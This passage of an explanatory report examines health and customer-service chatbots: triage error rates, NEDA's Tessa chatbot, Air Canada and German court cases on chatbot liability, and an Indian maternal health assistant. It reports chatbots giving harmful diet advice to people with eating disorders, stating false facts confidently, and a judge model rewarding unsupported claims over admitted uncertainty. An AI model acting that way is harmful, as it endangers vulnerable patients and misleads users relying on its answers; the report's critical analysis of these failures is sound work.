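The whole interval had to lie below the limit for the assistant to pass, so it could make at most about 11 errors on the urgent cases. It failed on both kinds of under-triage but passed easily on over-triage. Its overall accuracy of 84% would have hidden these failures. Because the assistant was so far below the over-triage limit, the natural fix is to make it escalate more readily. That will work only if it judged the 28 missed cases to be more worrying than the cases it rightly kept at a lower level, and the published rates don't show whether it did.

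Most of the serious errors came from cases on which the physicians disagreed. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases that all five agreed were urgent, and 25 (27%) of the other 94 urgent cases. A patient whose symptoms divide five doctors should speak to one, even if the urgency of the case is a matter of opinion, but the assistant told most of the 28 patients it missed to book a non-urgent appointment. The physicians read the full case summary, which the assistant never saw, so some misses may come from questions it failed to ask.

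Real patients would probably be harder to assess in some ways. Every simulated patient had a record of a medical visit in the past year, which many young adults don't have, and real people forget things or describe them in unexpected ways. The mix of cases would also differ. In the study, 378 of the 395 recommendations to seek immediate care (96%) were right, because more than half the cases were urgent. If 1,000 users had 50 urgent cases, 450 non-urgent cases and 500 cases fit for self-care, the same error rates would give about 47 correct recommendations to seek immediate care and 25 needless ones, so 65% would be right. Emergency departments might then start to discount the assistant's referrals, much as nurses discount alerts.

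All the researchers worked for Verily and held shares in it, which makes the failure they published more believable. They also cite a test which found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer assistant, under-triaged emergencies.

### What an assistant can borrow

The easiest practice to apply to an AI assistant is setting separate limits for missed and needless referrals. A clinic can set these limits before launch, as Verily did, and choose the threshold for escalation by weighing the harm of one error against the harm of the other. It should then check the results on its own patients, because the rate of needless referrals depends heavily on who is asking.

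A handover also needs a named recipient and a deadline. NHS 111 tells callers which service to use and within how many hours, and NEWS2 specifies the skills that the person who responds must have. "Please consult a healthcare professional" gives neither a recipient nor a deadline, so an assistant that ends a chat that way has declined to answer and left the patient to arrange the handover. It is safer for the assistant to send the case to a particular nurse's queue and, if nobody opens it in time, to send it to someone else. A chatbot for cataract patients forwards questions in this way when a doctor leaves them unanswered. NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires a prompt review by an independent clinician, who must report the outcome to whoever raised the concern, but sets no limit in minutes or hours.

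The same independence matters when a user asks an assistant for a person. If the model decides whether the request is justified, the user is appealing to the system that may have made the mistake. A button that always reaches staff avoids this. The English figures suggest that people might not overuse it, but that inference is shaky because pressing a button in a chat window takes no nerve, unlike ringing a hospital's emergency number about a sick relative. An assistant could therefore receive many more requests per user, and a service would have to count them in a trial before promising a quick reply.

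Ward scores mostly don't carry over to an AI assistant. It can't count a patient's breaths or measure oxygen in the blood, and the Royal College of Physicians designed NEWS2 for patients under the care of trained staff. Some people own a blood-pressure monitor or a watch that reads their pulse, but they may use it wrongly or only when they already feel ill. Telephone staff lack these measurements too, but they can hear slurred speech or someone gasping between words, which an assistant reading typed text can't.

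Wards also repeat their checks. A patient who scores 3 at noon will have another set of readings by six, so a wrong judgement rarely stands for long. An assistant that told the dizzy patient at nine in the evening to wait for the nurse could send a message at ten to ask whether the dizziness is worse. But if the patient doesn't reply, the assistant can't check whether they are asleep or have collapsed.

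## Two chatbots whose users could not tell which text to trust

A caller to NHS 111 hears a person reading from an approved script, but in a chat window, approved text and newly generated text look the same. In 2022 and 2023, users of two chatbots got answers that the organisations behind them later disowned. One chatbot had a script that researchers had tested in a trial, and the other linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

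### Tessa's script and its upgrade

A team of American psychologists developed an online course called Student Bodies, which uses methods from cognitive behavioural therapy to prevent eating disorders. It worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much for a course meant to reach many women. The team therefore turned it into a chatbot, Tessa, on the platform of X2AI, a company later called Cass. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations, using replies the team had written in advance.

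Writing the replies in advance didn't make them all safe. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back. The praise was meant for a different kind of answer. The team replaced it with neutral thanks, which still ignored the plan not to eat. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months, and after many corrections the team found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of comments. Such reviews suit scripted replies because a corrected line stays corrected.

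When a user asked something the script didn't cover, Tessa replied that it had no good answer yet and returned to the course.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Worry about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group at both three and six months. A broader measure of symptoms improved more at three months but not at six, and the chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in a thin ideal. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high with the chatbot (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 85% of the waiting-list group had stayed free of an eating disorder, about 92% of the chatbot group would have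 done so. This is a good result for something so cheap to run, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial didn't compare Tessa with a human helper.

MDedge reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had helped to fund Tessa, agreed to offer the chatbot on its website. NEDA had also run a helpline for more than 20 years, which tens of thousands of people used each year. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed the helpline's volunteers to say that NEDA was closing the line and would "begin to pivot" to automated help from Tessa. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Thompson later said these were two separate decisions that people had conflated. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA attributed the closure to growing legal liability and longer waits, while former staff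 called it an attack on their union. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped build Tessa, said the chatbot wasn't a listening ear in the way the helpline had been.

The trial couldn't justify replacing NEDA's helpline with Tessa. Chan and colleagues had screened out women who already had an eating disorder and told them how to reach the helpline, among other services. So the helpline was part of Tessa's original fallback, and many of the people who relied on the helpline were in a group on which nobody had tested Tessa.

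### The diet advice and three accounts of it

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa first discussed healthy eating habits, then weight loss, and gave her a daily calorie limit and a weekly target. Dieters often hear this advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. Global News reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice when she tried Tessa. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that NEDA first dismissed Maxwell's account and then deleted its response. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

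The vendor, the charity and the researchers explained this differently. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that in a 2022 systems upgrade the company had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she says that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and NEDA blames "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. The claim of trickery doesn't fit Maxwell's opening question, which was straightforward. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that every reply was pre-programmed in the version her team tested, because they didn't think AI was ready for these users.

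They also disagreed about earlier warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said the advice came from the scripted text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA knew of a problem with the new feature before Maxwell tried it.

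*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa had never been truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments. In the paper's example, a woman wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. But that was a stock reply of the kind that Chan and colleagues had brought in the tone detector to fix. The detector could pick the wrong text from a set that people had written, but it couldn't compose a diet plan, a risk that came with the upgrade.

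According to Cass, the upgrade let the chatbot write an answer when a question fell outside the script, where the tested version had abstained. Clinicians had prepared no answers to those questions. The trial's results therefore don't carry over to the upgraded version, even if every scripted line stayed the same, because the women in the trial never received generated replies. A service that adds generation to a vetted system needs a new test, at least of the questions that the system will now answer with generated text.

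Chan and colleagues had recommended reading transcripts even after a program is finished, because later changes can introduce new faults. In their own program, a new system-wide reminder had broken the command that let users opt out. A charity that buys a chatbot could require continued transcript reviews in its contract, along with notice of every change. The contract could also require a log of whether each reply came from the script or the model, which would have settled the argument about the snack advice in minutes.

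Language models have improved a lot since 2023, and a current one told that its users have eating disorders would probably not recommend a calorie deficit. That is a reason to run a trial of one, but the trial is still needed. Some researchers have stayed with scripts. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of another rule-based chatbot for people awaiting treatment.

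### A wrong answer with a link to the right one

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months arguing by email. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

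British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

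Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other wasn't. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

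Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the record doesn't show whether it used a language model, though the case often appears in lists of AI hallucinations. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still ran on scripts. An outdated or badly worded stored text is therefore at least as likely as a hallucination. If so, the chatbot gave a curated answer that was wrong because nobody had kept it consistent with the policy page.

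A link to curated text is therefore a weak safeguard. People follow links to learn more, and somebody who has just read a clear answer with a deadline in it has little reason to look for a contradiction, though experiments on trust would have to show how often users do look. Talking to a person didn't help either. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee the same day and asked what the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying later. An employee can catch a chatbot's mistake only if somebody raises the question, and from Moffatt's side the chatbot had already answered it.

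Air Canada's chatbot could have quoted the sentence ruling out late requests from the airline's policy page, instead of sending a separate text on the same subject. The airline would then have had one wording to keep up to date.

### Who is liable for the answer

Moffatt's case doesn't bind other courts, but German judges reached a similar result in 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic over answers its website chatbot gave in April 2025. The chatbot confirmed, when asked, that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors, but neither had completed specialist training. When asked which specialist title they held, the chatbot named one that doesn't exist. It offered to book an appointment both times.

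In its defence, the clinic described a typical retrieval-augmented system, which a contractor had built using only the clinic's own web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that these contained no false claims about the directors. But the pages had mentioned specialist titles held by other doctors who worked or had worked there, so the chatbot may have attached a colleague's title to the directors. A model that is free to combine correct documents can still give a wrong answer.

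The clinic also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that users know AI makes mistakes, and that patients would read the doctors' accurate profiles anyway. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm upheld the claim in full. It treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, and pointed out that the clinic had been able to stop them easily once it received a complaint. The clinic had told the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist, and had added a filter that removed the word from replies. (A stored answer giving each doctor's actual qualifications would have been more use to patients.)

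The judges compared the chatbot with an online contract generator from an earlier case, which assembled clauses that people had written. They accepted that the chatbot might differ in this respect, but held that this did not affect responsibility, because in both cases software answered the customer without human involvement. An operator therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the model made up the answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups the judgment with Moffatt's case as an early sign that courts will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's site. But the German judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

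Later in May a Munich court considered whether links to sources protected Google from liability for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The summaries had connected two publishing companies with scams. LG München I (2026) held that they were Google's own statements, partly because the linked pages did not make that connection. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should check. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally remove liability for it, and compared the summaries to newspaper headlines that make sense without the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The ruling was a preliminary injunction about a search engine, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that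 Google said it would appeal. A Hamburg court ruled similarly on a false claim by Grok, the chatbot on X, about an association's funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

The Munich court did not decide the case under the EU's AI Act, which it noted lets people complain to a regulator but leaves the remedies in national law untouched. For now, a clinic in Germany will learn more about its liability from the ordinary law on misleading advertising and false statements than from the Act.

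In China, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the chatbot's provider in January 2026. The chatbot had given a student false information about a university campus, insisted it was correct, and promised 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. The student sued for compensation. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court dismissed the claim for three reasons. The promise did not bind the provider, because an AI is not a legal person. The provider was liable only if it was at fault, and it had warned users of the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce false answers. The student had also shown no actual harm. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG, so the judgment is final.

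The rulings differ less than they seem to. Moffatt also had to prove carelessness and a loss, and could do so with two tickets and a screenshot. The German claimants wanted the courts to stop the statements, which didn't require proof of a financial loss. The Chinese provider ran a general chatbot that was wrong about somebody else's campus, while Air Canada and the clinic were wrong about their own refunds and doctors, which they could easily have checked. The rulings do disagree about warnings, which counted in the provider's favour in Hangzhou, whereas arguing that users know AI can be wrong did not help the clinic in Hamm.

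None of these rulings binds an American court, and none concerns medical harm. Still, NEDA cited legal liability as a reason for closing a helpline run largely by volunteers. If American courts adopted the reasoning of the judges in Hamm, a charity that moved its callers to a chatbot would be liable for the chatbot's advice too.

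## A maternal health chatbot in India that sends emergencies to fixed replies

After its upgrade, Tessa used prepared text for the questions its developers had expected and a model for the rest. A chatbot for pregnant women in India instead uses a language model to answer ordinary questions, such as what to eat, and sends text that experts wrote in advance when a message suggests danger.

The chatbot is part of askNivi, a WhatsApp service that the company Nivi runs with a public health non-profit and a hospital in Delhi. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* (Rawat, 2026) describes its use in Assam, which has the highest maternal mortality of any Indian state, at 195 deaths per 100,000 live births. By August 2025 the programme had enrolled 201,813 women, who receive two or three messages a week until 15 weeks after the birth. The service also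 invited women to type in questions, but it had only a script and couldn't answer them. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that can answer such questions. They tested it on 781 of the women's questions before any patient used it. The assistant doesn't diagnose or prescribe, and it has no nurse to hand over to, so it escalates by sending a message telling the woman to seek care.

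### From the message to the reply

The software first works out whether the message is about a pregnant woman, a woman who has given birth or a baby. It looks for phrases such as "weeks pregnant", "trimester" and "since delivery", though the platform's record of the week of pregnancy takes precedence. If it finds no clue, it assumes the writer is pregnant. A mother who types only "high fever since last night" about her week-old son could therefore get the advice for a pregnant woman.

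The software next applies its rules, which are fixed patterns of words. Six groups of patterns signal an immediate emergency: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Four more groups signal a need for care the same day, including for an infected wound or a baby moving less in the womb. To avoid an alarm over "no heavy bleeding", the software checks the 50 characters before each match and ignores the match if it finds a word such as "no" or "without". This check would also make it ignore the bleeding in "No sleep since yesterday, heavy bleeding", where "no" applies only to sleep.

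If no rule matches, a small model turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity of 0.50 or more counts as an immediate emergency, and one between 0.30 and 0.50 as a same-day case. This can catch symptoms that a woman describes in everyday words. But the software also uses similarity to decide how urgent her case is, when it only measures how closely her wording resembles a listed emergency. A vague account of a haemorrhage might score 0.35 and get the same-day reply, even though a haemorrhage needs immediate care. It would be safer to give each of the 22 descriptions its own level of urgency and use similarity only to decide whether the description fits.

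The fixed replies, or *templates*, are curated answers. One lists crisis lines for suicidal thoughts and another lists helplines for domestic violence. The template for medical emergencies tells the woman to get emergency care immediately and says that the chatbot can't advise on emergencies. The same-day template may end with a short generated passage, but the emergency templates never do.

Every other message goes to retrieval-augmented generation. A search picks seven passages from a vetted collection of Indian and World Health Organization guidance, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo writes a reply from them. It is instructed not to speculate beyond the passages and to say when they don't contain the answer. The first line of its output must be a label, either "pass" or a type of emergency. If the label is anything but "pass", the software discards the draft and sends the matching template. An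 emergency message that the rules miss therefore gets a second check from a much more capable model, which has the relevant guidance in its prompt.

### One symptom at different stages

The same symptom can lead to different replies depending on the stage. Jha and colleagues illustrate their policy with three symptoms:

| Symptom | Pregnancy | After birth | Neonatal | Newborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
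| Severe headache or changes in vision | Emergency | Same day | Emergency | Emergency |
| Fever of 102 °F or more | Same day | Same day | Emergency | Same day |
| Reduced activity or responsiveness | Same day | Same day | Emergency | Same day |

"Neonatal" and "newborn" normally mean the same thing, so a clinician checking this policy would have to ask which column applies to a week-old baby. In a worked example, though, a baby with a fever who isn't feeding counts as an emergency.

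The chatbot's rule for headaches after birth looks too lenient. If a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant reports a severe headache and blurred vision, the chatbot sends the emergency template. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. If she sends the same message ten days after giving birth, the chatbot tells her to get care that day, but pre-eclampsia can also start after birth. *Recognizing Urgent Pregnancy-Related Warning Signs*, by Barfield, who heads the reproductive health division of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tells women to get medical care immediately for either symptom, both during pregnancy and afterwards. The CDC's *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms* adds that problems due to pregnancy can appear up to a year after delivery. The CDC writes for American women, but a woman in rural Assam who lives hours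 from a hospital has even more reason to leave at once.

Each condition in a rule is another way for the rule to fail. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month on WhatsApp. A language model extracts the symptoms from each message, and 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency. One pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the nurses received no alert because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled under general health. The clinicians widened the rule to all pregnancies, which they could do without changing the model.

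Noora's team also tested whether it helps to infer details such as the trimester from the message. The system caught 81.0% of emergencies with or without this step, perhaps because the enrolment records already held most of what the rules needed. AskNivi asks women for their due date when they sign up, so its records may also be a better guide than phrases in a message, as long as someone updates them after the birth.

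### Results on 150 invented patients

To test the triage, the project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, each with symptoms, a stage and the correct level of urgency. The researchers turned these into questions in the style of real users.

| Correct level | Escalated | Not escalated | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergency | 43 | 2 | 95.6% |
| Same-day emergency | 35 | 10 | 77.8% |
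| Not an emergency | 9 | 51 | 15.0% |

Of the 90 emergencies, the chatbot escalated 78 (86.7%) and missed 12. That is 13% under-triage, well above the 5% that trauma systems aim for, but 10 of the 12 missed cases were less urgent. The chatbot missed only 2 of the 45 immediate emergencies, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The scoring was also generous, because any escalation counted as a success. A woman with a seizure who got the same-day template would be counted among the 43 immediate emergencies the chatbot caught.

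These rates combine the rules, the similarity check and GPT-4-Turbo's labels, so they hold only for that model. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI put GPT-4-Turbo on its list of models to withdraw in 2026. A user there pointed out that the list left out the April 2024 version, which the name refers to, so it was unclear whether that version would be withdrawn. Any service that runs for years will eventually have to replace its model. A newer model would probably label messages better, but staff should still repeat the test, because changing the model also changes which messages the second check catches.

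### How many alarms would be real

Of the 87 cases that the chatbot escalated in the test, 78 were real emergencies, or 90%. That figure depends on the mix of cases, since 60% of the test cases were emergencies. If e is the share of messages that are emergencies, r the share of emergencies that the chatbot escalates and f the share of other messages that it escalates, then

share of alarms that are real = r × e / (r × e + f × (1 − e)).

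Suppose that 2% of 10,000 messages are emergencies. At the rates measured in the test, the chatbot would catch 173 of the 200 emergencies and miss 27. It would also escalate 15% of the other 9,800 messages, or 1,470 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real.

| Emergencies among 10,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 173 | 27 | 1,470 | 11% |
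| 15% | 1,300 | 200 | 1,275 | 50% |
| 60%, as in the test | 5,200 | 800 | 600 | 90% |

The number of false alarms is very uncertain, because the 15% comes from only 60 cases. The 95% interval runs from 8% to 26%, which means about 800 to 2,600 false alarms in the first row.

One real alarm in ten may still be acceptable. The first row has 8.5 needless escalations for each emergency caught, and most people would probably think a missed emergency far worse than that many needless trips to a clinic. But each trip may involve a long journey and cost a woman in Assam a day's wages, and it adds to the load on crowded hospitals. No nurse filters the alarms, so the women themselves would get alert fatigue, and someone who has gone to hospital twice for nothing may ignore the third warning.

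### Four alarms in 781 real questions

Of the 781 questions that women had actually sent, the chatbot answered 17 with a template. Thirteen of these replies refused questions that it had classified as off-topic. The other four were emergency escalations, and three maternal health experts judged all four correct. At the test's false-alarm rate, the chatbot would have escalated about 117 questions even if none of the women had an emergency.

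The test's non-emergencies were probably harder to classify than real ones. The partners built their profiles from symptoms, so even a harmless case involved something like back pain, which is easy to mistake for a danger sign. Many real users ask about food or rest, which resemble none of the 22 descriptions. Real emergencies may also have been rare, because the old service collected questions to guide its development and couldn't answer them, so a woman who was bleeding had little reason to write to it.

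From June 2026, Noora's new system flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages as emergencies, or 18.7%, and nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. Excluding those, about 15% of all messages were emergencies, not counting any that the system missed. That figure may be somewhat high, since busy nurses can leave false alarms unmarked. On 427 test messages that two clinicians labelled independently, 38% of the flags were wrong, and at that rate about 12% of the live messages would be emergencies. Either figure is far above askNivi's four in 781. Noora serves many families with high-risk pregnancies or babies who have been in special care, and they know that a nurse will read their messages. Once askNivi can answer questions too, women will probably send it more symptoms, so its old questions are a poor guide to how many emergencies it will get.

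A more worrying explanation is that the chatbot missed emergencies among the 781. Many Indian users type their own language in Roman letters, often mixed with English. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of the Hindi messages to an Indian maternal health organisation were in Roman script, and that language models triaged such messages less accurately. Four leading models couldn't classify 12.8% of non-emergencies for lack of information when the messages were in native script, and 25.2% when they were in Roman script. Converting the messages to native script before triage recovered most of the lost accuracy.

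Noora's vocabulary includes the phrase "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which means that the baby isn't moving. AskNivi's published patterns are in English, so they would match this phrase only after translation. Jha and colleagues' pseudocode translates the message before triage, but their list of settings puts translation after it. In their tests, recall was between 86.7% and 88.0% in English, Hindi and Assamese, which suggests that the triage works in all three languages, at least when the message is clear.

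The experts' review doesn't show how many emergencies the chatbot missed, because they checked the routing of only the 17 questions that had triggered a template. Jha and colleagues report no false negatives for the emergency template, but an emergency that triggered no template would have gone unchecked. The chatbot caught four emergencies, which may have been all of them, but if 2% of the 781 questions were emergencies, there were about 16 and it missed about 12. The experts also thought the chatbot should not have refused one question, in which a woman described her pain vaguely, because they considered it a potential crisis.

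Experts also rated 59 generated answers, some of them from a version without retrieval, and found no serious safety problem. That is reassuring, but with only 59 answers the true rate of serious problems could still be 6%, or about 47 of the 764 questions that triggered no template. The team could have had someone read all 764. Tessa's developers reviewed more than 800 comments an hour, and although judging medical risk takes longer, this would have taken a few days at most. In Noora's normal service, nurses already read the messages and can report an emergency that the system missed. They didn't report more missed emergencies after the new system arrived.

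### Passages that are on the topic but not enough

For those 764 questions, the quality of the answer depends on the search. A search engine ranks passages by how similar they are to the question, but a passage can be on the right topic and still lack what the answer needs. A woman might ask for the signs of pre-eclampsia and when to seek care. One part of a guideline may list the symptoms, another the blood-pressure limits and a third the point at which to go to hospital. If the search returns only the list of symptoms, the model can write an accurate answer that doesn't tell her when to go to hospital.

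Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated guideline can be sufficient and still mislead. *SURE-RAG* (2026) lists several ways passages can be insufficient. They may name the right thing without the relation the question asks about, contain only one step of a longer chain, or contradict each other.

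Similarity works well for finding passages on the same subject as a question, but poorly for telling whether they contain enough to answer it. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested how well word overlap could pick out the questions that a passage answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, overlap scored 0.993 when the other questions were on unrelated subjects, but only 0.573 when they were unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. A maternal health collection mostly presents the second, harder problem, because nearly everything in it is about pregnancy or babies.

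Models often answer even when the passages they are given don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, and the models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions. Insufficient passages can also be worse than none. In a result the paper cites from Joren and colleagues, the share of wrong answers rose from 10% with no passages to 66% with insufficient ones. Chen and colleagues propose a small scorer that judges the passages before the main model writes anything. It takes 37 milliseconds and scored 0.837 on average across six collections of questions. It makes mistakes, but it could be used to route a question to further search or to abstention.

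Jha and colleagues built a test of 100 synthetic questions. For each question, a language model marked passages as containing part of the answer, only related, or irrelevant. On average, 6.5 passages per question contained part of the answer. Their search merges two rankings, one by shared words and one by meaning. Each passage gets 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list it appears on, which favours passages that both methods find. A passage that comes fifteenth on both lists gets 0.027 points, more than the 0.016 for one that comes first on one list and is missing from the other.

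A second model then reorders the results. With the chosen model, the top ten results contained 43% of the useful passages on average, compared with 22% when searching by wording alone and 35% by meaning alone. For 12% of the questions, the top ten contained no useful passages, so the only good reply would have been to say that none had been found. GPT-4-Turbo receives only seven passages, so it will often write its reply without some of the relevant guidance.

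A general-purpose reordering model scored higher on this test, at 48%. The team chose MedCPT, a medical model, because it more often moved passages about danger signs to the top, and the answers produced with it to the real questions got better marks for correctness and for flagging emergencies. Those answers got worse marks for grounding, which measures whether the passages contained what the answer needed. This was a reasonable trade-off for a service whose priority is emergencies, but it makes the instruction to admit gaps more important.

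### Four versions compared

To find out what retrieval and triage each added, the researchers ran the 781 real questions through four versions of the chatbot, all using GPT-4-Turbo. Another language model, Google's Gemini Pro, scored the answers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Criterion | Model alone | With triage | With retrieval | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
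| Flagging emergencies | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Admitting ignorance | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Avoiding needless information | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Grounding in the passages | – | – | 2.48 | 1.89 |
| Completeness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Reply in the user's language | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.31 |

The version with both scored best on correctness, flagging emergencies and acknowledging when it lacked information. Retrieval alone improved none of these, which fits the finding that passages on the right topic are often not enough. The model alone gave the most complete answers, probably because nothing limited what it could include. A clinic would usually accept less complete answers, unless they leave out when to seek care.

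Most of the improvement, however, must have come from changes in the generated answers rather than from the templates. When the team added triage to retrieval, the mark for correctness improved by 0.18 and the mark for grounding by 0.59. Even if all 17 templates had moved an answer from the worst mark to the best, the average over 781 questions would have changed by only 0.04. The version with triage also had stricter instructions, which may explain why the generated answers improved. The comparison is therefore evidence for the whole package, but provides little evidence about the value of the router.

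The same sum casts doubt on Jha and colleagues' explanation for the decline in the language marks, which they attribute to the templates being only in English. In the version without retrieval, 17 English templates couldn't have moved the mark from 1.24 to 1.83. Either that version sent far more templates, or many of its generated answers were also in the wrong language. Having templates only in English is still a serious fault, since a woman who reports heavy bleeding in Assamese may be unable to read the reply that tells her to go to hospital. It is easy to fix, because there are so few templates that a translator and a clinician can prepare each of them once in every language.

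### A judge that disliked "I don't know"

The reliability of these marks depends on the model that gives them. In early trials, Gemini Pro agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that admitted uncertainty and rewarded fluent ones that made unsupported claims. It also treated India-specific guidelines as mistakes. If the team had used those marks to choose between versions, they would have favoured one that guessed, even though the chatbot was instructed to abstain when it lacked evidence.

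Other judge models have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested several, including GPT-4o, and found that all of them gave lower marks to answers that expressed uncertainty, whether or not the content was correct.

Gemini Pro's marks agreed more closely with the experts' when the researchers showed it the retrieved passages and told it to check each claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. Two versions of the chatbot had no retrieval, so Gemini Pro had no passages for checking their answers. Its comparisons of versions with and without retrieval are therefore less reliable than its comparisons of versions with and without triage. Even after the change, its agreement with the experts on correctness was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.45, so some of the disagreement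 comes from the difficulty of the task. The team used the model's marks to compare versions during development and left the final judgement on safety to clinicians.

The experts reviewed 59 generated answers and found serious factual errors in two. One treated a baby's slow growth as possibly normal without stressing that a doctor should check it. The other reassured a woman by assuming a stage of pregnancy she hadn't mentioned. The chatbot could have asked how many weeks pregnant she was, as a nurse would have.

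### The pilot

Nivi and its partners have since begun a small pilot on WhatsApp, but they don't seem to have published any results as of December 2026. Xu, Jha and Gottron's *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* describes plans to randomly assign users to the old scripted service or the new one, and to develop ways for the chatbot to ask for missing details. The wider programme in Assam will collect data until June 2027.

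The planned trial will compare how much women use each service and what they report about their health behaviour, but neither measure counts missed emergencies. To count those, the researchers would have to read a random sample of the messages that triggered no template, or ask women a few days later whether they had needed urgent care.

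## Semantic caches: when a stored answer fits a new question

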